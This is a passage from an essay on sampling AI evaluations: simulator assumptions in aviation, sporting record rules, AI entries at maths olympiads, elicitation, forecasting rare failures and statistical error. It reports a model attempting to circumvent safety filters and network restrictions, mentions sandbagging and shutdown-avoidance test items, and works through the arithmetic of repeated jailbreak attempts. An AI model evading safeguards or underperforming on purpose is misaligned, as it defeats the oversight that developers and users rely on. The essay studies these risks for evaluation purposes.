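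One failed run is weak evidence about the effect of a delay, especially since at least one attempt on the same runway failed without a delay. The data from the real flight are more convincing. In the 40 seconds after its highest point, the aircraft sank from about 3,060 to 1,650 feet, partly because it was gaining speed. A 35-second delay would have used up much of the height it needed to glide back. Even with an immediate turn, the briefed pilots failed in nearly half their attempts, and a failed return to LaGuardia could have ended in a crash in Manhattan.

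The simulations also showed that the A320's approval had relied on exceptional flying. The assumption that the fuselage would stay mostly intact on water depended on touching down at an angle of about half a degree. In 11 of 12 usable runs, the angle was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees, and Sullenberger's had been 3.4. Only an Airbus test pilot met the target, by approaching fast, levelling off a few feet above the water and letting the aircraft slow until it settled. The NTSB judged that other pilots were highly unlikely to manage this without engine power or special training. Regulators had approved the aircraft without anyone checking whether other pilots could do this, despite the rules against relying on exceptional skill.

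### The alarms missing from Boeing's simulator

Unlike the Hudson simulations, where the pilots knew too much, Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX gave pilots too little to deal with. The aircraft had a system called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

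The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on preliminary accident reports, lists four assumptions that Boeing had made about such a failure, in line with FAA guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognise it and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
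- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

The ban on designs that need exceptional skill is meant to make manufacturers prove that their aircraft can be flown without it. Here the ban also served as an assumption about the pilots.

Boeing had pilots assess the problem in a simulator, but its engineers reproduced only the tail movement that pushed the nose down, not the false sensor reading that caused it on the real flights. That reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

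Three crews faced the combination and responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the captain switched off the powered adjustment of the tail, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again, and the crew reached their destination. The crew on the next flight countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the same switches as the first Lion Air captain, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance, and the data suggest that they later turned the power back on. Someone who had seen only the first flight could have concluded that trained crews could handle the failure.

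The NTSB called for more robust ways to check assumptions about how pilots will respond. HeraldNet reported a suggestion that tests include regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots. This would help, but regular pilots in Boeing's original simulation would still have had no alarms to distract them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that what happened differed from Boeing's assumptions because crews faced several alarms at once.

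### Why Kipchoge's fastest marathon was not a record

Rules for sporting records have a different purpose, which is to let people compare outstanding performances fairly. They don't exclude athletes for being exceptional, but they restrict the help athletes can get.

In October 2019 the Kenyan runner Eliud Kipchoge covered the marathon distance in 1:59:40 in Vienna, almost two minutes faster than his own world record of 2:01:39. The run did not count as a record because record rules require an open race and don't allow fresh pacemakers to join partway through. Kipchoge was the only competitor, and 41 pacemakers took turns running in a formation that sheltered him from the wind. A car projected laser lines onto the road to guide them, and helpers on bicycles handed him drinks.

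Kipchoge later ran 2:01:09 in an ordinary race in Berlin in 2022, and his compatriot Kelvin Kiptum ran 2:00:35 in Chicago in 2023. Both times were official records. Kipchoge's time in Berlin was 89 seconds, or about 1.2 per cent, slower than his time in Vienna. The gap gives a rough idea of how much the special conditions helped, although he was also three years older in Berlin. Help can make a far larger difference to an AI system, as the change of harness did for GPT-6 Astra.

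The course can also disqualify a time. Geoffrey Mutai ran 2:03:02 in Boston in 2011, 57 seconds faster than the world record, but it did not count as a record because Boston's course drops too far and runs mostly in one direction, so a tailwind can help runners nearly all the way. The rules also cover equipment. In January 2020 the governing body, World Athletics, announced that runners could compete in a new shoe only after it had been on open sale for four months.

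Even an official record shows little about what other runners can do. It guarantees only that the record-holder had roughly the same kind of help as earlier record-holders.

### A mathematics contest with no rules for machines

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has detailed rules of this second kind. Under its *Regulations* (2025), organisers generally refuse requests for extra time, a computer to write on or a separate room if other contestants would benefit from them too. Students can't sit the final selection exams of more than one country in the same year, so nobody gets two chances to qualify.

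No equivalent rules covered the AI companies that tried the IMO problems in July 2025. They had not agreed with the organisers on how much computing power to use, what instructions to give their models or how many attempts to make. A company could also withhold a poor result, whereas the IMO publishes every student's marks.

The companies also used different graders. OpenAI asked three former IMO medallists to mark its proofs, while Google DeepMind had the contest's own coordinators do it. Luong and Lockhart (2025) described Google DeepMind's results as "officially graded and certified" in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, but added in its last lines that the IMO's review "does not extend to validating our system, processes, or underlying model".

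Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google DeepMind's score of 35 points. But he also said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods" behind the AI results, according to Scientific American. It did not know how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Coordinators could mark a proof without knowing how many others the company had discarded.

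The conditions also varied between companies. Harmonic, a start-up, posted solutions to five problems in the proof-checking language Lean, and ByteDance reached silver-medal standard with four. Such systems needed specially written versions of the questions and took days to answer them. All of these companies could compare their results with students' medals, even though their systems had effectively taken different exams.

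The IMO's regulations for its July 2026 contest, last updated in December 2025, do not mention AI entrants either. Only school students of about 20 or younger can compete for medals, which excludes machines. But the regulations set no conditions for a company that tries the problems on its own and announces a score.

### The 2026 contest for AI models

Another contest for school students, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), set such conditions for a separate AI track in August 2026. Companies had to register their models by 15 July and could enter up to three, only one of which could be closed to the public. On each of two days, the models had six hours to solve three problems that the organisers released at the start of the students' round.

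After starting a run, people could watch its output and restart the server after a technical failure, but not correct or improve an answer. Companies had to declare the tools, human-written prompts and other outside resources they used. The organisers also expected them to publish the cost. Each model had to write a short technical report on every problem within 30 minutes of the end of the day. All entries appeared in one ranking, but only publicly available models whose results the jury could reproduce were eligible for awards.

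These rules address all three things Dolinar said the IMO could not verify, but they depend heavily on trust. Companies run their models on their own machines, so the jury must rely largely on the companies' disclosures to know that nobody intervened. Each company can also nominate a member of the jury. Companies report their spending, but the rules don't limit it.

The rules also allow a generous 50 submissions per problem. If each submission independently has a 5 per cent chance of being good enough, at least one of the 50 will succeed 92 per cent of the time. If the model sees its score after each submission, it also has a way to pick out its best attempt that most users lack. The organisers planned to publish only each model's percentile among the AI entrants, so the ranking can't show how many problems a typical entrant solved.

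### Spending limits and two-hour interviews

The ARC Prize contests limit resources directly. In 2025, programs competing for the prize money ran without internet access on about $50 worth of computing per submission, and their makers had to publish the code to collect a prize. ARC Prize has also set a $10,000 limit for systems outside the contest. In December 2024 it reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the original ARC-AGI test within that limit, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing. A company that could choose which score to advertise would have good reason to give only the higher one.

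A low spending limit makes it more likely that others can afford to repeat a result, but it doesn't make the conditions typical. Many people use commercial models over the internet, and the 2025 prize rules excluded those models. A ChatGPT user would learn more from a test of ChatGPT with its usual tools than from a test of the best program that runs offline for $50.

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $10,000 each on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and they agreed on rules for deciding the bet. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass. In this test, judges exchange text messages with people and a computer and try to tell which is which. Under the rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each candidate. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The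 judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as those of two of the three people.

The length of the interviews matters. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a human persona. The participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. The bet requires two-hour interviews, which give a judge many more chances to notice something odd.

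Requiring two of the three judges to agree gives some protection against a fluke, but less if many machines take the test. A machine with a 30 per cent chance of fooling each judge, independently of the others, would fool at least two of them about 22 per cent of the time. If five such machines took the test, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that at least one of them would fool two or more judges. The ranking requirement makes a lucky pass less likely.

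### What the rules control, and how they fail

Eligibility rules, the conditions that a person, system or run must meet before its result counts, control six main things.

| What the rule controls | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Appendix J's mix of ages and sexes | It leaves out people who matter, such as passengers in poor health |
| Help and conditions | No fresh pacemakers in record marathons | The test omits a real difficulty, such as the 737 MAX's alarms |
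| Number of attempts | No student may try out for two IMO teams | A company makes its extra attempts in private |
| Advance registration | The IOAI's July deadline | A company enters several models and advertises only the best |
| Disclosure | The FDA's request for details of staff not chosen | Readers never see the details |
| Repetition | IOAI awards only for results the jury can reproduce | The repeat has the same unusual conditions |

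Advance registration stops a competitor from withdrawing silently, as the team in Tao's thought experiment could. If the contest uses new problems, a company also can't benefit from a lucky score in private testing, as it could on Chatbot Arena. But it can still benefit from a lucky result in the contest itself by entering three models and advertising only the best.

Disclosure works only if people pass on the details. The NTSB stated plainly that simulations with an immediate turn did not allow for the time a real crew would need, yet some readers learned only that Sullenberger could have made it back to the airport.

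Repetition can make an unrepresentative result more persuasive than it should be. Eight successful landings show more than one would about what briefed pilots can do, but a hundred more would not have shown what happens when a pilot needs half a minute to understand the problem. Similarly, a jury that reruns a model with the developer's prompts and harness can confirm that the developer reported its score honestly, but not that other users will get similar results.

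A test of typical performance should allow the help that ordinary users will have and no more. Banning calculators from an exam or the internet from an AI contest makes the contest fairer and competitors easier to compare, but it can also make the results less typical, because most people who do mathematics or use AI at work have both. The FDA's guidance better matches ordinary use. It bars untrained operators from asking an expert in the room for help, but lets them phone the manufacturer's helpline if buyers will be able to.

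## When is the exceptional run the right thing to measure?

The FDA keeps experts out of its studies because a clinic needs to know what results its own staff will get from a test. A company that wants to know whether its AI model could help someone make a weapon needs to measure exceptional runs, because the people it worries about may be experts, and a model that usually refuses to help them could still sometimes help. Typical performance is also a poor guide to rare but serious failures, and to what many people will be able to do in a year.

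### Attackers who need only one success

Someone with a headache may ask a chatbot about it once or twice, but an attacker can rephrase a request for forbidden information a thousand times. If each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting past the model's refusals, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator who reported only the pass@1 score, 0.1 per cent, would make the model look far safer than it is.

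Attackers may write better prompts than most users, give the model extra tools and, if they get a copy of it, retrain it. Safety evaluators therefore put a lot of work into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, training or extra computation to get the best performance they can from an AI system.

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to eliciting a model's capabilities strongly enough to minimise the risk of underestimating it. Their efforts must at least match what realistic attackers could manage, and must also match the tools and software that people are expected to use with the model. Matching a realistic attacker is a less demanding standard than achieving the best result anyone could ever get.

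Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the highest score on each biology test as an estimate of the model's "capability ceiling". Anthropic ran the tests on several snapshots of the model, saved at different points in training, and on a version without safeguards. On two long tasks about obtaining and designing a virus, Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872, both above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic treats as notable.

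Taking the highest of several scores inflates the result, as it did on Chatbot Arena. Suppose a model's true score is 0.78 and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. A single measurement will exceed 0.80 about 16 per cent of the time, but the highest of four will do so about half the time. This bias is a fault in an advertisement but easier to defend in a safety test, where a false alarm leads to safeguards that may hinder some legitimate biologists, while a missed danger could kill many people.

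Evaluators can also underestimate the best a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models (Anthropic, 2026). A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators can respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or by assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored.

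An attacker gains more from repeated attempts if they can recognise a success. A hacker finds out quickly whether an attack on a server has worked. A novice with 1,000 different sets of laboratory instructions, only one of them correct, may have no easy way to find the right one. The "one success is enough" argument is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology, at least when the attacker is a novice.

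Each attempt may also risk exposing the attacker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers either restrict what a model will do or quickly detect and act on misuse. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success and a 1 per cent chance of getting the attacker banned, the attacker will succeed before being banned only about 9 per cent of the time. Bans protect less if attackers can open new accounts, and not at all if they have their own copy of the model.

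### Would a novice get the same help?

Companies define their danger thresholds partly by who would use the model. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI each have one threshold for people with modest skills and another for people with a lot of expertise or support.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of weapon | With the model, a well-resourced team can do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
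| OpenAI (April 2025) | The model meaningfully helps people with a basic relevant technical background to create known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the whole job without people |

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead describes users by their resources. Its first threshold for such weapons concerns help for people with low to medium resources.

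Neither the "novice" in OpenAI's framework nor the science graduate in Anthropic's is an ordinary member of the public. Anthropic's "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic, for its higher threshold, measures it against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

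*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's lower threshold does not say whether the model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried to make a weapon, that would be the difference between one success and 10,000. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" does not specify a proportion either.

A more general objection is that experts' success with a model may greatly overstate what a novice could do with it. In the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it. A company that treats every high score as proof that novices have become dangerous will restrict useful models unnecessarily.

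The usual reply is that a ceiling is useful because it limits what everyone else can do. If experts with good tools and plenty of time cannot get dangerous help from a model, novices almost certainly can't either. An expert who finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can also post it online, where novices can copy it without understanding why it works. A trial with novices takes months, and the model may be out of date by the time the results come in.

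This reply justifies using expert elicitation as a first screen. A low score is reassuring about everyone, but a high score leaves open what novices can do until somebody tests people with the relevant level of skill. In the meantime, companies have to decide what to assume. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes its lower threshold, and treats Opus 5 as if it does. OpenAI treated its August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna as having reached its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. For a newer model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. The user's skill hardly matters then, because a model at that level could find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

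High scores on short tests can also overstate what a model would contribute to a long project. Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, but Anthropic judged it less capable of developing new weapons. Part of the evidence was an experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two runs. In one, it gave up on telling the two targets apart and produced 17 unranked designs, and in the other it produced nothing. It kept getting stuck checking its own work.

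Two failures show that the model is unreliable at this task, but they are weak evidence of how well it can perform at its best. A model that succeeded three times in four would still fail twice in a row about 6 per cent of the time. An attacker with enough money could run it again, perhaps with an instruction to spend less time on checks. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run these experiments at scale, and that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers. Its estimate of the model's best performance could therefore be too low.

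### Failures too rare for a test to show

A model can cause harm at scale without any attacker. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses will occur about 100 times in 10 million. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 1 per cent chance of showing it, and an evaluator would need about 300,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 30,000 failures in 10 million uses.

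Some rare failures matter much more than others. A hundred spelling mistakes in 10 million conversations are harmless, but an agent that gets around its security restrictions is more worrying. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Opus 5, it caught the model trying to circumvent safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its outputs. The model was trying to finish users' tasks, not pursuing a goal of its own. At a rate of 0.005 per cent, 10 million outputs would still include 500 such attempts.

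*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting such events from much smaller tests. The method comes from extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the height of the worst flood in a century from a few decades of measurements.

An ordinary test records whether each prompt produced the bad behaviour. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that it would, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1 per cent, and that figure is informative even if the model refused every time in the test. Researchers can calculate the probability of one exact harmful answer directly from the model. If many different answers would count as harmful, they have to sample the model repeatedly, which takes much more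 computation.

The next step is to see how quickly the probabilities rise among the most dangerous prompts. The researchers convert each probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

and take the ten prompts with the highest scores. Under fairly general conditions, the share of prompts that score above ψ should follow a simple pattern at the extreme end:

log(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this straight line to the ten points and extend it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 prompts, they read off the score that only one prompt in 100,000 should exceed, then convert it back into a probability.

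Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should work about 0.2 per cent of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 per cent. Developers can therefore use a test in which the model never misbehaved to predict that some prompts will sometimes work.

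Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They had another model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from small samples and checked them against the remaining prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. But the average error across all their settings was equivalent to a factor of about 50.

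For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts in the test, most of which were nowhere near dangerous. Its forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 250 on average, and it underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method. The difference was far greater when they forecast what share of prompts would work often. The extreme-value forecasts were off by a factor of about six or seven on average and the bell curve's by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000, which suggests that typical prompts are a poor guide to extreme ones.

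The researchers also forecast whether any system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, would make the model choose an undesirable action on multiple-choice questions. Some were about gaining power and avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

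Even if no single prompt is very dangerous, the total risk can be high. If 100,000 people each send a different prompt with a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one person will receive a harmful answer. A developer who searched only for the most dangerous prompt would miss this risk.

The forecasts depend on the test prompts coming from the same distribution as those in real use. That may be roughly true for ordinary customers, if the developer uses records of past conversations or a small trial release, but not for attackers who learn from each refusal and change their next prompt. The ten highest scores can also vary a lot between samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a badly wrong forecast. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect the pattern to hold further, but popular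 models receive billions of prompts a day, and checking the forecasts at that scale would be expensive.

Deliberately searching for the worst prompt avoids some of these problems, but it can find a failure so unusual that no customer would ever trigger it, or miss a common one because the search covered the wrong prompts. Developers need strong elicitation to protect against attackers and forecasts from realistic prompts to protect against accidents.

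### From a silver medal to full marks

An exceptional result may also be worth measuring because it shows what will soon be ordinary. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a good test of this because it has new problems every year and a public scoring system.

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. According to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, far longer than students get. Before the next contest, Epoch AI argued that the extra time did not matter much, because engineers can usually make a system faster once it can do the task.

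The two gold-level systems of 2025 read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the students' time limit, but neither was available to the public. The public models tested by *MathArena* (2025), a project that tries models on new competition problems, did much worse, all scoring below 40 per cent. The top one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully solved one problem and came fairly close on two others when Epoch AI counted the best of four attempts. For each attempt, the model wrote 32 solutions and picked one through a knockout contest that it judged itself, so the best result came from 128 drafts.

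Epoch AI argues that the 2025 gold medals mainly showed better reliability, partly because the companies could submit only one solution to each problem. All five proofs they got right were free of logical gaps. A system that solves each of five problems 80 per cent of the time will solve all five only a third of the time, while one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time will do so 77 per cent of the time. No program could check these English-language proofs automatically, so the systems had to judge for themselves when a solution was good enough. The argument is about the reliability of the whole system, though, which may have discarded drafts before submitting a solution.

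Epoch AI mentions a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who reported getting a gold-level result from Gemini 2.5 Pro by building software around it, with no extra training. This was already a hint that public models could do better with expert help, and it gave an early view of what later models would do without that help.

By July 2026 the top score had become fairly common among AI systems. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks. Xiaohongshu said the organisers had graded its solutions and that the rules banned human help. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and said all four scored 42 out of 42.

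The clearest evidence for a public model is Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5. The model wrote four solutions to each of six problems, without tools or a harness, and a panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then gave full marks to one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance. If the panel was right about all 24, the model's average success rate on these problems was probably at least 88 per cent. That is much better evidence of ordinary performance than a single perfect paper. However, two of the three judges were Claude models, and the test used the highest effort setting, which many users would not choose. One solution also ran out of space, and Anthropic repeated that attempt at a lower setting.

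Cline, which makes an AI programming tool, measured the cost in a test of eight models. AI graders marked each proof without being told which model had written it. The gold-medal cutoff was 29 points.

| Model | Best score out of 42 | Cost of best run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 |
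| Qwen 3.6 35B | 16 | $0.23 |

The 12-cent gold medal in Cline's headline is itself an exceptional result. Cline made several attempts with every model, added up the best score on each problem and reported the cost of only the best run. DeepSeek V4 Flash finished one point above the gold-medal mark, so an ordinary run could easily fall short. The cost would stay low even with more attempts, since ten runs at the same price would come to about $1.20, although choosing the best answers would require a good grader. Kimi K3 got full marks from Das but only 35 from Cline, so the harness, the grading or luck must have made a considerable difference.

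Unreleased systems at two of the world's richest companies reached a gold-level score, and within a year so did models that anyone could use for a few dollars or less. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July 2026, and two months later GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice that with either harness.

### Records that stayed exceptional

People tell the story of the Olympiad because the early result became ordinary, but many other early results have not. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airliner matched it in the 20 years after it retired. Steve Faloon's 79-digit memory span is also still exceptional. His method was never secret, but it took more practice than most people would ever want to do.

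An exceptional AI result can benefit more people than a human one, because a company can copy a trained model for millions of users, while anyone who wants Faloon's skill has to practise from the beginning. But a copied model helps only if the ability carries over to new problems. The specialised harness that let Claude Opus 4.6 master one ARC-AGI-3 game made no difference on another, so copying that harness would have helped very few people.

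Even at the Olympiad, it was hard to tell in advance which system would lead to ordinary use. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70 per cent chance of a gold medal if Google released its results. It expected general-purpose language models to solve probably about three problems, with only a 5 per cent chance that they would either find a creative solution or solve the third or sixth problem, usually the hardest. They solved five, including the third, which was unusually easy that year, and Google's gold medal came from a version of Gemini. Epoch AI had already noted how little anyone had heard about AlphaProof since its silver medal, and that its hardest solution relied on a long case-by-case analysis, an approach most mathematicians would expect to fail on more interesting problems.

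Nobody knows what share of impressive AI demonstrations become ordinary within a few years. Lists of past breakthroughs can't provide the answer because they leave out the demonstrations that led nowhere. Willison had a similar problem with OpenAI's ten proofs, which he found hard to judge without a count of the failures. A researcher would have to list demonstrations as companies announce them, decide what counts as ordinary use, and check every one after a fixed time, including those that nobody mentions any more. The result would depend heavily on how success was defined. For example, a list from 2024 would include AlphaProof's silver medal. Ordinary users could soon get that score from other systems but not from AlphaProof, so the medal would count as a success only if the definition allowed other systems.

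## How should an evaluation sample typical performance?

A tally of past demonstrations would not help an insurance company that wants to know how often an AI agent would handle its customers' requests correctly next month. The company has to try the agent on a sample of requests, and it should make its choices in this order:

1. State the claim, for example "the agent handles a request correctly on a single run, without staff stepping in".
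2. Name the populations that the claim covers: which requests, which customers and which runs.
3. Fix the help the agent gets, including its harness, instructions, effort setting and spending limit.
4. Register the number of tasks, people and runs, and the rules for excluding any of them.
5. Draw the tasks and people at random or by quota.
6. Report every run.

The company should settle the claim, the populations, the help and the numbers before any scored run, because people who have seen the results can find reasons to allow one more tool or discard an inconvenient customer. If it registers 500 runs and publishes 430, readers will know to ask about the other 70. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes a demanding form of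 registration in which evaluators write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model.

Fixed help can include instructions that the company has spent a month improving, if its customers will get the agent with those instructions. But the company must improve them using different requests from the ones it scores. The International Network suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the rest for a final test that nobody looks at beforehand. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that when coding agents improved a program using one year's data, the gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year.

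A purely random sample may contain too few of the cases that matter. Suppose 90 per cent of requests are routine and 10 per cent are disputed claims. A random sample of 100 would include only about ten disputes, so the company might sample 50 of each instead. If the agent then handles 80 per cent of the routine requests and 40 per cent of the disputes, its plain average is 60 per cent. To estimate typical performance, the company has to weight each group by its share of real requests, which gives 76 per cent.

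### More tasks or more runs?

An average score can be wrong because the sampled tasks were unusually easy or hard, or because the runs were lucky or unlucky. With T tasks and K runs of each,

variance of the average = B/T + W/(TK)

B, the variance between tasks, measures how much the true success rate differs from one task to another. W is the average variance within tasks, which is p(1 − p) for a task with success rate p. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and a 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

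The patchy agent from the discussion of pass@k always solves half the tasks and solves each of the others 40 per cent of the time. Its average is 70 per cent, and every task's success rate is 30 percentage points away from that, so B is 0.3², or 0.09. W is 0.12, the average of 0 for the tasks it always solves and 0.4 × 0.6 for the others.

| Standard error, in points | 1 run per task | 5 runs per task | Unlimited runs |
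|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 500 tasks | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

With 100 tasks, the error can't fall below 3.0 points, however many times each task is run. Using 500 runs to test 100 tasks five times each gives an error of 3.4 points, while testing 500 tasks once each reduces it to 2.0.

Writing a good task can cost far more than running it, which shifts the balance back towards repetition. The number of runs per task that gives the most precision for the money is

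K = √((W/B) × (cost of a task / cost of a run))

If a new task costs 12 times as much as a run, the patchy agent should make four runs of each.

One run per task also can't distinguish a patchy agent from a steady one that solves every task 70 per cent of the time. Both will fail about 30 tasks in 100, with the same standard error. A second run of each task helps a lot, because the patchy agent's two results will agree on 76 per cent of tasks and the steady agent's on 58 per cent.

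The formula assumes that the evaluator wants to know about tasks outside the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this "generalized accuracy", and uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the test questions alone. For benchmark accuracy, B drops out of the formula, and more runs can make the error as small as the evaluator likes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A contest organiser may need only benchmark accuracy, but the insurer needs generalized accuracy because next month's customers will bring new requests.

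### Runs within tasks within settings

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) organises an evaluation into scenarios (such as retail or banking), tasks within each scenario and runs of each task. The evaluator averages the runs of each task, then the tasks in each scenario, then the scenarios, and calculates the error separately at each level. Evaluators often treat every run as separate evidence about the whole population instead, and Milletarì and Kundu measured how far this can mislead.

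In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48 per cent. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks did not change the average, but it gave a standard error of 2.5 points when the correct figure was 7.3. An evaluator would need more than eight times as many tasks to actually reduce the standard error to 2.5 points. The incorrect standard error keeps shrinking as runs are added, so evaluators who repeat their tests most can be the most overconfident.

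Milletarì and Kundu then applied the framework to the Qwen model that Li and colleagues had trained on business tasks. Its average rose by 14.5 points in banking support but only 3.9 in retail. After training, the success rate rose on 291 of the 507 tasks, fell on 126 and did not change on 90. Some of these changes are due to chance, but a company whose work resembled the 126 tasks where it fell might have been better off with the old model.

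The test's five scenarios are themselves a small sample. The trained model's average of 60.8 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3 points either way for further tasks of the same kinds. If the five scenarios are taken to represent business work in general, the margin is nearly 7 points, and even that assumes they were chosen at random. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

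A test score is less precise when many of the questions are related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong, so its answers are not independent. Accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Comparing two models takes more data than people tend to expect. Giving both models the same questions helps, because many of the same ones are usually hard for both and part of the luck in choosing questions cancels out. Even so, in Miller's example an evaluator needs about 969 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, assuming no random variation between runs. With one run per question and the run-to-run variation from another of his examples, the same formula gives about 3,900.

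*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on a widely used test of software repair. The score from a single pass through the test varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the pass. Many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points, so some may be noise.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove this noise, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. On a true-or-false test at temperature zero, a model always gets right a question it would otherwise get right 60 per cent of the time, and always gets wrong one it would otherwise get right 40 per cent of the time. In his example, this triples the variance between questions, which sampling more answers per question cannot reduce. Some randomness also remains at temperature zero, where Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points.

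### What a small sample can show

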